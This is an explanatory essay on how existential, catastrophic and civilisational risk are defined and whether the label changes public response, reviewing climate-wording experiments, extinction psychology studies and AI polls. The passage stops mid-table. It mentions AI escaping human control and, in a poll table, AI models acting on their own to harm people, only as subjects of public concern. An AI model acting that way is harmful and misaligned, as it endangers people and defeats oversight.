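# Existential risk framing in public communication, and whether the phrase "civilisational risk" changes the response

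## What existential, catastrophic and civilisational risk mean, and what a frame is

Existential risk framing presents a danger, such as nuclear war, climate change or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as a threat to humanity's survival or entire future. Scientists, campaigners and some of the people who build AI use it in the hope of winning attention and political action. Speakers who worry about frightening people, boring them or sounding like cranks can instead call the risk "catastrophic", "societal-scale" or "civilisational". Evidence on whether the choice of word changes what people think and do is hard to interpret without knowing what each word covers.

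In practice, the choice of frame often comes down to the wording of one sentence. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who works on supervising advanced AI systems at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted the post along with an open letter signed by Marks and more than 1,300 other employees of AI companies. The signatories warn that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they don't mention extinction. In the same week Marks's colleague Evan Hubinger used the bluntest wording of the three when he gave a 10 per cent chance that AI without proper safeguards would "kill all humans" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*).

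Benthall (2026) was annoyed by the bracket in Marks's phrase *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, and asked what outcomes could be similar to extinction. Philosophers have had an answer for more than twenty years, though few people outside their field have heard it.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) graded dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable, meaning that the victims can recover or cope, or terminal, meaning that they die or suffer damage that permanently cripples their lives. For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".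 Bostrom calls a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years extremely horrible, but classes both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

A later paper, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), lists four classes of existential risk. Humanity could die out early, or it could survive but stagnate forever without reaching "technological maturity", by which Bostrom means economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. It could also reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects.

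Existential risk is defined by permanence, so a disaster that killed billions but then passed would not count. To explain why permanence matters, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would take away all of that future history. If Parfit guessed right, the academic term marks a boundary that most people do not feel, which is a reason for caution about using it in public communication.

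Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that potential. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. According to the passages collected in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, most of the potential must be gone, though a remote chance of recovery may remain. Convergence Analysis also advises writers who mean extinction to write "extinction", because many write "existential" instead.

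Outside this literature, "existential risk" can mean very different things. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a catalogue of scholarly work for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped these by shared references and excluded eight groups as off topic, including work that applied "existential risk" to a person's illness.

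### Global catastrophic and civilisational risk

Global catastrophic risk is the broader term. It means a risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the term lacks "a single crisp definition", and the highest proposed threshold, counted in deaths, is about two hundred times the lowest. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, sets it at a tenth of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. Cremades (2026), introducing a survey of such risks in the journal *One Earth*, put it at roughly a quarter of humanity, or severe disruption of systems such as food, energy or governance. Lawmakers apply "catastrophic" to harms far smaller than any of these.

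Covid-19 easily meets the lowest threshold but killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, put the toll at probably over 20 million deaths and the economic loss at over 10 trillion dollars. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people, also falls between the two thresholds.

"Civilisational risk" refers to threats to organised society as a whole, but it lacks even a set of rival thresholds, so each speaker decides how much damage is enough. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, counts two "civilisation-scale risks", climate change and AI, which leaves out nuclear war. Digital Watch's *Anthropic CEO warns of civilisation-level AI risk*, a summary of an essay by Dario Amodei, includes job losses and authoritarian misuse among the dangers, along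 with biological threats, and in the same few lines also describes them as "existential". Resilience's *The British government recognizes ecological degradation as a national security threat* (2026) says economic growth is causing the collapse of "this civilisation", which seems to mean the present growth-based order rather than cities, writing or government as such.

Ord's book uses a stricter sense than these, in which the collapse of civilisation is a permanent return to life without agriculture. The same word therefore covers everything from mass unemployment to the end of farming.

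Writers also blend the terms. Wenger (2026), in *Existential Risk*, calls nuclear war and asteroid strikes existential threats to "human civilization as it exists today", even if some people survive. The German disaster-prevention network DKKV describes global catastrophic risks as events that could, among other things, threaten the foundations of civilisation.

### Four cases

Applying all three terms to the same four outcomes shows where they part company.

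| Outcome | Existential? | Global catastrophic? | Civilisational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity and the rest recover | No | Yes, if the bar is 10 million deaths or a tenth of humanity. If it is a quarter, only through severe disruption | Depends on whether institutions hold |
| A nuclear war wrecks much of the world, which then recovers | No | Yes | Yes, on most uses |
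| A world dictatorship lasts for ever | Yes | Yes, if lost well-being counts. No, if only deaths count | Unclear: organised society survives |
| Humanity goes extinct | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the word understates it |

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one group of modellers who estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine caused by smoke blocking the sun. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. Even 5 billion deaths would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, and Bostrom thinks they probably would, even after a complete collapse of global civilisation. Calling such a war "catastrophic but not existential" would sound monstrous, even though it would be a correct use of the terms.

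That verdict assumes we already know humanity recovered. Nobody knows this beforehand, so a war that might destroy humanity is an existential risk even if humanity survives it. Bostrom made this point in 2002 about an all-out nuclear war between the great powers, but did not count a smaller one between India and Pakistan as an existential risk.

The dictatorship is existential only because of how long it lasts. Ten years of it would be endurable in Bostrom's sense, but if it never ended it would belong in the same class as extinction. A philosopher could have given Benthall this explanation of "similarly bad outcomes". But a death toll does not measure this harm, and it is doubtful that a listener who hears "existential risk from AI" thinks of a well-run tyranny.

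Extinction is the only outcome with a plain yes in every column. For the other outcomes, replacing "existential" with "civilisational" changes the claim and sometimes makes a true sentence false.

### The dispute over the terms

Scholars of existential risk disagree about the field's terms. Cremer and Kemp (2021) give the most thorough criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They object that the usual definitions measure disaster by the loss of future value, and so assume a moral theory before any analysis of risk begins. If people lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for the next billion years without major technological progress, they would never reach technological maturity. Bostrom's scheme would therefore class their world with near-term extinction by nuclear war, as a worst case for humanity. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

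Ord's wording nominally avoids this because it doesn't specify what "potential" means. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is, and that an author's values are harder to see in an abstract definition than in Bostrom's, where they are at least explicit. They also make the practical objection that the definition doesn't specify how much potential must be lost, or how sure we must be that it won't come back. Two analysts can therefore apply the same definition to the same risk and disagree, with no way to settle it.

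Some of this criticism comes from people who favour the kind of ethics that gives great weight to vast future populations. Arepo, for example, finds it strange that an "existential catastrophe" need not affect anyone's existence or be a catastrophe that anyone alive would notice.

The defenders also have a case. Bostrom says that the seriousness of a risk depends on a standard of value, and he sets out the one his paper uses. Ord compares a civilisation that locks in its present state to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child does not suffer immediately, but the damage may last a lifetime.

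Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the field into four inquiries. Extinction ethics would cover how bad human extinction would be, and why. Existential ethics would cover which forms of society, and which futures, are worth having. The study of catastrophic risks would examine what causes global disasters and how likely they are, and the study of extinction risks would examine how such disasters, or anything else, could kill off the species. People with opposed ideas of a good future could then work on the same estimate of the chance of extinction.

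"Extinction" is easier to use in public speech because it is an ordinary word, while "existential risk" is a term of art. But a definition limited to extinction no longer counts a permanent dictatorship as a risk and leaves it as a topic in ethics. That is also a value judgement, because counting only deaths ranks survival above liberty. Researchers do not seem close to agreeing on a definition. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field's short history into three waves of research, distinguished partly by how they define the key terms.

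### Same facts in other words, or other facts

To frame an issue is to choose one of several ways to present it. Researchers distinguish equivalence framing, which changes the wording but not the facts, from emphasis framing, which emphasises different facts or aspects of the issue.

Hubinger's estimate is an example of equivalence because it can be worded as a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or a 90 per cent chance that it does not. Anyone who accepts one version has to accept the other, so if two audiences react differently, the wording is responsible. The post Marks wrote and the letter he signed are an example of emphasis. The post put extinction first, while the letter focused on the speed of AI research and the lack of any means to slow it. A reader could agree with the letter and reject the post, so if the two texts produced different reactions, the cause might well be their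 content.

Whether the phrase "civilisational risk" changes the response is a question about equivalence, where the danger stays the same and only the label changes. Most arguments among campaigners are about emphasis, such as whether a warning about AI should dwell on extinction or on lost jobs, or whether one about the climate should describe the year 2100 or next summer. Talking about jobs instead of extinction changes the subject, so its success would not be evidence that labels matter.

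The effect of a label is easy to confuse with the effect of the outcome it brings to mind, because the labels are not synonyms. Suppose one group reads about "existential risk" and pictures an asteroid, while another reads about "civilisational risk" and pictures a long power cut. If the first group is more alarmed, the asteroid may be the reason. A clean experiment describes the same outcome to everybody and varies only the label. Extinction is the safest outcome to describe, since all three terms fit it. Real warnings rarely keep to one outcome and one label. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* uses "extinction" and "societal-scale risks" in the same sentence.

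The clean experiment may miss an effect that the label has in headlines. Its participants have just read a full description of the end of humanity, so they hardly need an adjective to understand how bad it is. Headline readers may see only the adjective, so a label that has no effect in the experiment might still influence what they imagine.

### What counts as a response

"Response" is also too loose a word. A warning can have an effect at any of six points, which make a rough ladder:

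1. Understanding: the listener can say what the warning claims.
2. Belief: the listener thinks it true, or likely enough to take seriously.
3. Worry: the listener feels uneasy about it.
4. Salience: the issue ranks high among the problems that the listener thinks important.
5. Policy support: the listener favours some measure against the danger.
6. Effortful action: the listener gives up time, money, convenience or a vote for it.

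Progress can stop anywhere on this ladder, because each rung requires something the one below does not provide. People may misunderstand the risk to begin with. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction. Someone may believe a danger is real but feel nothing because it seems far away. Salience is a ranking, so worry about a danger may grow without changing its salience if worry about rent, for example, grows faster. People support a policy only if it sounds workable and they have some trust in whoever would run it. Agreeing with a survey question takes a few seconds, but acting requires what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one is able to take it.

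A message's effect can also shrink at each step from belief to worry to action. Suppose, for illustration, that a message convinces ten more people in every hundred, that half of those ten begin to worry, and that one in five of the worried writes to a politician. A study that measured belief would show a gain of ten percentage points, but only one person in every hundred would have been moved to write.

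People also don't always take these steps in order. Benthall finds something irrational in the arguments about AI and extinction but is still "all for AI regulation", and so supports the policy without the belief that campaigners usually try to instil first. Marks describes the reverse, saying that AI developers, especially senior ones, believe their technology could end humanity but keep building it because there is money in it and because they think they are in a race with less responsible rivals.

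## Whether swapping one phrase for another changes the response

Calling a danger a "civilisational risk" probably doesn't change the response by much. No published experiment seems to have compared the phrase, in either spelling, with another name for the same danger, so the answer has to be inferred from similar swaps, most of which concern the climate. In the largest recent studies, the choice between well-known names for climate change shifted concern by a few percentage points and made little or no difference to what people said they would do. Only "climate justice" did clearly worse, and two-thirds of Americans did not recognise that term. "Civilisational risk" is not widely known either, so on its own it may well move people less than a plainer warning would.

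### Names for the field

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works for charities and their funders, has come closest to testing the phrase. It studied how the public responds to the names that effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most useful ways of doing good, uses for itself and its causes. In one pilot survey of about 2,100 US adults, a third rated how much they liked names alone, such as "existential risk reduction", a third rated descriptions without names, and the rest saw both together.

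"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had identical descriptions, of a field that seeks to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies "that place civilization at risk". People who saw names and descriptions together saw this description under only one of the two names, which allows the comparison an equivalence test needs. Rethink does not compare the two names in its discussion. It reports that, without a description, "global catastrophic risk reduction" did well, a little behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving", while "existential security" did rather badly. "Longtermism", the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, did badly with or without a description.

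Most names scored lower without a description than with one, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. Rethink suspects that these people did not know what the names meant. If so, a low score for an unexplained term reflects having no opinion more than dislike.

People were judging fields that reduce risks, so these ratings don't measure alarm. A name that makes a charity sound worthwhile might not work well as a warning. The description was also the same under every name and mentioned civilisation, so the survey cannot show whether that word helped.

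An earlier round of tests is known only second-hand. In the discussion under Alexander's *Long-termism vs existential risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that Rethink had found "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" to do a fair amount better than "existential risk". Another participant could not find the results on Rethink's website and asked for a link. A psychology professor in the same discussion, like Alexander, expected talk of existential risk to grab more attention than talk of longtermism. Both views could be right, since people often pay attention to things they dislike.

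Testing different wordings is more reliable than guessing their effects. Rethink set up prediction markets on six of its comparisons, and the traders backed the wrong answer in four. In one survey, about 700 US adults read about strengthening health systems against pandemics, and about 700 read about preventing pandemics that "could threaten the destruction of humanity". They liked the two causes about equally, which might surprise people who worry about sounding like cranks. The descriptions differ in content, so the survey tested a change of emphasis rather than a change of label. Memories of Covid-19 may also have made the drastic version sound less far-fetched than it would for another danger.

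### Climate change, crisis and emergency

Climate researchers have better evidence, partly because editors and campaigners changed their vocabulary. In 2019 the Guardian announced that it would prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". Its editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, thought the old phrase too gentle for "a catastrophe for humanity", according to USC Price School's *Just say "climate change"*. People who argue for or against the phrase "existential risk" reason in much the same way.

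The best-known swap is an older one, between "global warming" and "climate change". In an experiment reported in 2011, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues asked Americans whether the phenomenon was real, using one term for some and the other for the rest. Among Republicans, 44 per cent said global warming was real and 60 per cent said climate change was, while Democrats gave nearly the same answer either way. The terms are not perfect synonyms, because a cold winter can look like evidence against warming but hardly against climate change. Even so, the 16-point gap suggested that the choice of label could strongly affect the response.

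Soutter and Mõttus later repeated the test and did not find the effect. Two psychologists who study climate language say in *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (The Conversation, 2024) that the old partisan differences between the terms have faded. The original result may have been partly luck, or the terms may have lost their partisan associations once everyone used them. Either way, a communicator who chose a phrase because of the 2011 result would have been relying on an effect that did not last.

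Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart ran one of the first experiments on the newer, more urgent terms. According to the environmental news site Grist, they showed more than 2,300 people invented tweets from news organisations that were identical except for the words "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". Some tweets were about threats such as wildfires, and others about responses such as new state climate plans. Whichever term people saw, they felt much the same about the climate, backed climate policies to the same degree and were equally likely to think that action would help. The only difference was that people found news organisations that wrote "climate emergency" slightly less trustworthy.

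Feldman told Grist that the lack of effect was a surprise, and offered two explanations. One was that tweets are short, and longer exposure to the terms might have more effect. The other was that the terms had become so common that readers might no longer notice them. "Climate crisis" was appearing 20 times as often as in 2018, and "climate emergency" 76 times as often. The second explanation would not apply to "civilisational risk", which is still new to most people. Readers might therefore notice it more than "crisis", though presumably not if it became as common.

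*Comparing the effects of climate change labelling on reactions of the Taiwanese public* (Hung and Bayrak, 2020) found a similar result in a very different setting. In a telephone survey of 1,892 adults, half heard "climate change" in 13 questions and the other half heard "climate crisis". The questions covered worry, moral obligation, plans to act, voting and how often people discussed the subject. None of the 13 showed a statistically significant difference. Average worry, for example, was 4.05 with "change" and 4.07 with "crisis".

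Hung and Bayrak found eight differences when they divided the sample by sex, age, education and outlook on life. Men who heard "climate crisis" said they talked about the subject less often, while women expressed a stronger intention to reduce their own impact. They interpret some of these differences as a backlash, but ten subgroups answering 13 questions make 130 comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold chance alone would produce six or seven "significant" differences. The widest gaps, among people with an individualistic outlook, come from comparing 23 people with 33 or 34, too few to base a communication strategy on.

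Other researchers have tested whether wording affects people's willingness to act. Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, compared ten terms, ranging from "greenhouse effect" to "global boiling". They recruited 6,132 people for two experiments, one in 63 countries and one in the United States. In the international experiment 74 per cent were willing to take climate action, and in the American one 57 per cent, but the term they saw made no difference to their intentions. This held for old and young, left and right, and richer and poorer participants. The statistical method they used can distinguish evidence of no effect from a failure to find one, and here it strongly favoured no effect.

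Goldwert and her colleagues concluded that "subtle terminology" is a poor use of campaigners' resources. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) objected to the word "subtle". It asked whether the difference between a "crisis" and a "change" is really so small, and whether there are moral, historical and even legal reasons to choose words carefully. The objection has force, because a writer who believes that the situation is a crisis has a reason to say so whether or not it persuades anyone, as does a scientist who believes that AI could cause extinction. But the experiments were about persuasion, and if the terms differ greatly in meaning, it is more striking that the response hardly changed.

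### Why an unfamiliar name may do worse

Some swaps do change the response. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". They asked participants how familiar the term was, how concerned they felt, how urgent it was to act, and whether they would support climate-friendly policies and eat less red meat.

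Green Queen's *Climate Crisis?*, a report in the food trade press, says that 72 per cent of respondents were concerned about "global warming", 68 per cent about "climate change" and only 48 per cent about "climate justice". The crisis and emergency labels fell in between, and neither made action seem more urgent than the older terms did. Support for policies varied less, at 81 per cent with "global warming" and 76 per cent with either "climate change" or "climate crisis". A digest by the British Psychological Society quotes the researchers as calling the differences in willingness to act "small at best".

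The university's press office announced that "the gentler approach is more effective", which is a reasonable summary of the answers on concern. But USC Price School also reports that policy support and willingness to eat less meat were roughly the same whichever term was used.

The researchers attribute the difference to familiarity. Close to 90 per cent of participants knew "climate change" and "global warming", but only a third knew "climate justice". As Bruine de Bruin put it, "It's harder to feel concern about something you're not sure you've heard of." People who did not know the term they were given were generally less likely to express concern, see urgency, support policies or agree to eat less meat. USC Schaeffer's *'Climate Justice' Is Unfamiliar in Hard-Hit Neighborhoods* describes a later survey of 1,048 people in Los Angeles County, which found the same order of concern among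 richer and poorer residents. Statistically, people's limited familiarity with "climate justice" accounted for its poor ratings.

Familiarity was not randomly assigned, so people who recognise "climate emergency" may simply be those who follow the news and were already worried. "Climate justice" refers to the fact that poor people suffer most from a problem they did least to cause, so participants who say it does not concern them may be answering a different question from those asked about "climate change". USC Price School says the phrase may also divide people politically. The 20-point gap between "climate justice" and "climate change" therefore reflects unfamiliarity, meaning and politics in unknown proportions. Bruine de Bruin and her co-author Gale Sinatra warn in The Conversation that the newer terms might not raise concern even if they became commonplace.

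Still, familiarity fits Rethink Priorities' finding that people stayed neutral about names until they read a description. "Civilisational risk" is probably unfamiliar in the same way. People know the word "civilisation", but a newcomer can't tell from the phrase what would happen, to whom or how badly. The same is true of "existential risk", so swapping the two replaces one obscure term with another, whereas "extinction" is a familiar word.

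In *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding*, Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025) tested whether explaining climate terms helps people understand them and makes them more willing to act. They took eight expressions from reports by the UN's climate panel and gave 285 people either the original sentences or clearer ones. For example, "tipping points" became "tipping points where it is too late to stop climate change". Readers of the clearer sentences generally understood the terms better and felt surer of their answers, but they were no more inclined to take public transport or buy efficient appliances. The participants were mostly young and highly educated. The researchers calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small gain in willingness to act.

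### Style and substance in writing about AI

The closest experiment on AI changed the language of whole articles. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether human-like descriptions of AI mislead the public, as many critics believe. The researchers made two versions of published articles about chatbots' underlying models and about recommendation systems. One version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

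Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained, of whom 718 had read one of the edited packets.

The human-like wording had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. The only sign of an effect was weak evidence that human-like descriptions of language models changed opinions about whether AI could match teachers. With so many outcomes, one weak result is unsurprising.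 Participants also saw much more altered wording than a single adjective in a headline.

The other 97 participants read excerpts from three openly alarming articles. One warned that AI might soon rival the "immense power of nuclear weapons" and that the clock was ticking. After reading them, people took a less positive view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Opinions can therefore change within an hour, so participants' stubbornness is a less likely explanation for the null result on wording.

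The comparison has weaknesses. Hou and colleagues judged the alarming articles only by how people's answers changed after reading them, with no control group for that test. Some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The questions on safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so the second set may have prompted gloomier answers. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because people answered the same single question both times.

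The evidence was inconclusive on whether the alarming articles made people more worried about losing control of AI, and it favoured no change in worry about AI replacing workers. Readers seem to have come away thinking worse of AI in general, without clearly accepting the particular danger that warnings about existential risk usually describe.

Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. That is plausible, but their alarming packet combined alarming facts with alarming language, and they did not test the two separately. A version that made the same claims in neutral language would have shown how much of the effect came from the wording.

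### What else "civilisational" brings to mind

Unlike "existential", "civilisational" is already an established term in political argument. In the 1990s the political scientist Samuel Huntington popularised the phrase "the clash of civilisations" to forecast that conflicts after the Cold War would run along cultural and religious lines. In December 2025 the US National Security Strategy warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure", which it tied to migration, falling birth rates and the loss of national identity.

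In this usage there are several civilisations, and the threat to one may come from the people of another. Someone who warns of civilisational risk from AI or nuclear war means a single civilisation that everybody shares. Readers can easily tell the two senses apart in a paragraph, but less easily in a headline.

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this affects how people hear warnings about catastrophe. Some conservatives might warm to the phrase "civilisational risk" because it sounds like their own cause, while some liberals might suspect a culture war. Readers outside Europe and North America might wonder whose civilisation the speaker means. If the phrase gained five points in one half of a population and lost five in the other, the average would not change, and an experiment that reported only the average would miss both effects.

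There are two reasons to doubt that the effect would be large. The phrase "civilisational risk from AI" includes its subject, so few listeners would think it was about immigration. What later happened to the 2011 climate result is also a reason to be cautious about simple explanations of how supporters of different parties react to particular words.

### What the null results can rule out

Failing to find an effect means little if a study was too small to find one. Suppose that 65 per cent of people would be concerned on reading one phrase and 70 per cent on reading another. A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, needs this many people per wording:

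n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30] ÷ (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two groups' answers. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller differences require many more people. Telling 65 per cent from 68 per cent takes about 3,900 people per wording.

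The same formula can be solved for the smallest difference between two wordings that each experiment could reliably have detected, if about two-thirds of people answered yes. Where researchers do not report group sizes, the table assumes equal groups.

| Experiment | People per wording | Smallest difference it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, five climate terms | about 1,030 | 6 points |
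| Hung and Bayrak, two climate terms | about 950 | 6 points |
| Feldman and Hart, three climate terms | about 770 | 7 points |
| Goldwert and colleagues, ten climate terms, both experiments together | about 610 | 7 to 8 points |
| Hou and colleagues, human-like wording, both technologies together | about 360 | 10 points |

None of the studies had enough people to detect a five-point difference reliably, let alone a three-point one. The table slightly understates what they could detect, because most used rating scales, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers. In Taiwan, for instance, the published averages and spreads imply that "crisis" changed worry by somewhere between a fall of 0.07 and a rise of 0.11, on a scale where people typically differed from the average by about one point. That range allows for only a small effect. Similarly, Goldwert and colleagues' evidence for no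 effect may count strongly against a sizeable effect but still be compatible with a tiny one.

These results give little support to the hope that a new phrase will transform public opinion. A ten-point jump would have been hard to miss in any of the four climate experiments, and none appeared when "crisis" or "emergency" replaced "climate change". All four could have missed a gain of two or three points. A gain that small might still be worth having, since changing a word takes almost no effort, but probably not all of the added concern would lead to action.

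### A fair test of the phrase

A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could choose one outcome, human extinction from advanced AI, and randomly assign people to see it called an "existential risk" or a "civilisational risk", with every other word the same. Half of each group would see only a headline, where the label could have the most influence, and the other half would see the headline followed by a full description of the outcome.

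Before asking how worried people are, it would help to ask them to explain the warning in their own words, to check whether "existential risk" and "civilisational risk" bring different disasters to mind. Some answers might also mention migration or the decline of the West, which would be the first real evidence about the political associations of "civilisational".

The researchers should choose in advance a main outcome that matters to campaigners, such as support for a named law, and state the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If they chose three points, they could call the labels equivalent only if the whole margin of error fell within three points of zero. A question about how trustworthy the speaker seems would be worth adding, given what happened with "climate emergency". A second survey a few weeks later would also be worth adding, because people meet a political phrase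 many times, while participants in these experiments mostly see it once.

Detecting a five-point difference between two labels, with nothing else varied, takes about 2,740 people in all. The same number would be enough to detect a political split in which a change of label gains five points on one side and loses five on the other, because the gap between the sides would be ten points. This assumes the two sides are about the same size. Detecting a gap of only five points between them would take about 11,000 people. If the study tested both labels in the headline and in the description, it would need roughly 5,500 people to detect a five-point difference in each setting, slightly more than Bruine de Bruin and colleagues recruited for their five climate terms.

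## What people understand by extinction, and how poll wording moves the answer

When specialists warn of human extinction, they usually have in mind both the deaths and the loss of everything humanity might have gone on to do, but most of their listeners think mainly of the deaths. Derek Parfit guessed this in his thought experiment about two nuclear wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* and found that he was right.

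### Deaths and the lost future

Schubert and colleagues asked 257 people in Britain to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. Most of them, 213 people, ranked the outcomes in that order. These 213 then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or that between 80 and 100 per cent dead. Only 23 per cent chose the second, an answer the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

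In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and on average they rated the need to prevent it at 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. People want to prevent extinction, but most seem to see it as the extreme end of a range of disasters.

Other participants read altered versions of the three outcomes. The whole experiment had 1,251 participants in Britain, and the researchers repeated it with 855 in the United States. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

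| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any surviving humanity goes on to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions take attention away from people dying, and in Britain both roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States, the effect of the sterility version was small enough to be due to chance. The share also roughly doubled in both countries when people were reminded that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.

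Schubert and colleagues think the reminder changed people's answers because people neglect the long term until someone mentions it, and might agree with Parfit if they thought harder. In support, they found that people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But people who read the original version weren't told that the survivors would recover. Anyone who assumed that losing 80 per cent of humanity would finish off the rest had good reason to think that extinction added little, and the reminder corrected that assumption. The reminder also gave only one side of the argument, since nobody read a matching one about the victims.

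Parfit's lesser war killed 99 per cent of people, but the researchers changed this to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem plausible. Counting deaths alone, the first step is then four times as large as the second, rather than 99 times. The main result is more convincing because this change should have made it easier to choose the second step, and most people still chose the first.

The researchers also gave the original version to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 (86 per cent) found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The sample was tiny and recruited largely through the effective altruism movement, but the share is far higher than the 23 per cent found earlier. People who write warnings about extinction seem to understand the word differently from the people who read them.

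Replacing "existential" with "civilisational" may therefore remove a distinction that most listeners were not making. A speaker who wants them to make it needs to emphasise the future in a sentence or two rather than change the label. Schubert and colleagues measured only a moral judgement, so their results don't show whether this emphasis would also make listeners more worried or more willing to act.

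In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied what people picture when they think of extinction. Most participants assumed a catastrophe involving a great deal of suffering, and they split about evenly over whether it would be sudden or gradual. But when the researchers gave them a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the most popular included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying. People seem to care about the lost future when prompted to consider it.

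The answer options may even affect how many people call extinction bad. Schubert and colleagues offered "bad" or "not bad", and 78 per cent of Americans chose "bad". Coleman and colleagues added "neither good nor bad" and specified the next hundred years. In their two American samples, 69 and 66 per cent chose "bad", and about a quarter chose the middle option.

### Four polls about AI

Polls about AI have the same problem. In October 2025 just over half of Americans said it was likely that AI would destroy humanity, and by the end of September 2026 nearly three-quarters were concerned about a threat to human survival. The two figures come from different questions, so they don't establish that fear rose steeply.

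Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* gives the wording of the first poll, by Yahoo and YouGov. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) paraphrases the question from a poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico, while Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) quotes that poll's answer labels. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed later that September.

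| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate risk, significant risk or almost certain | 63% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Worried | Most |
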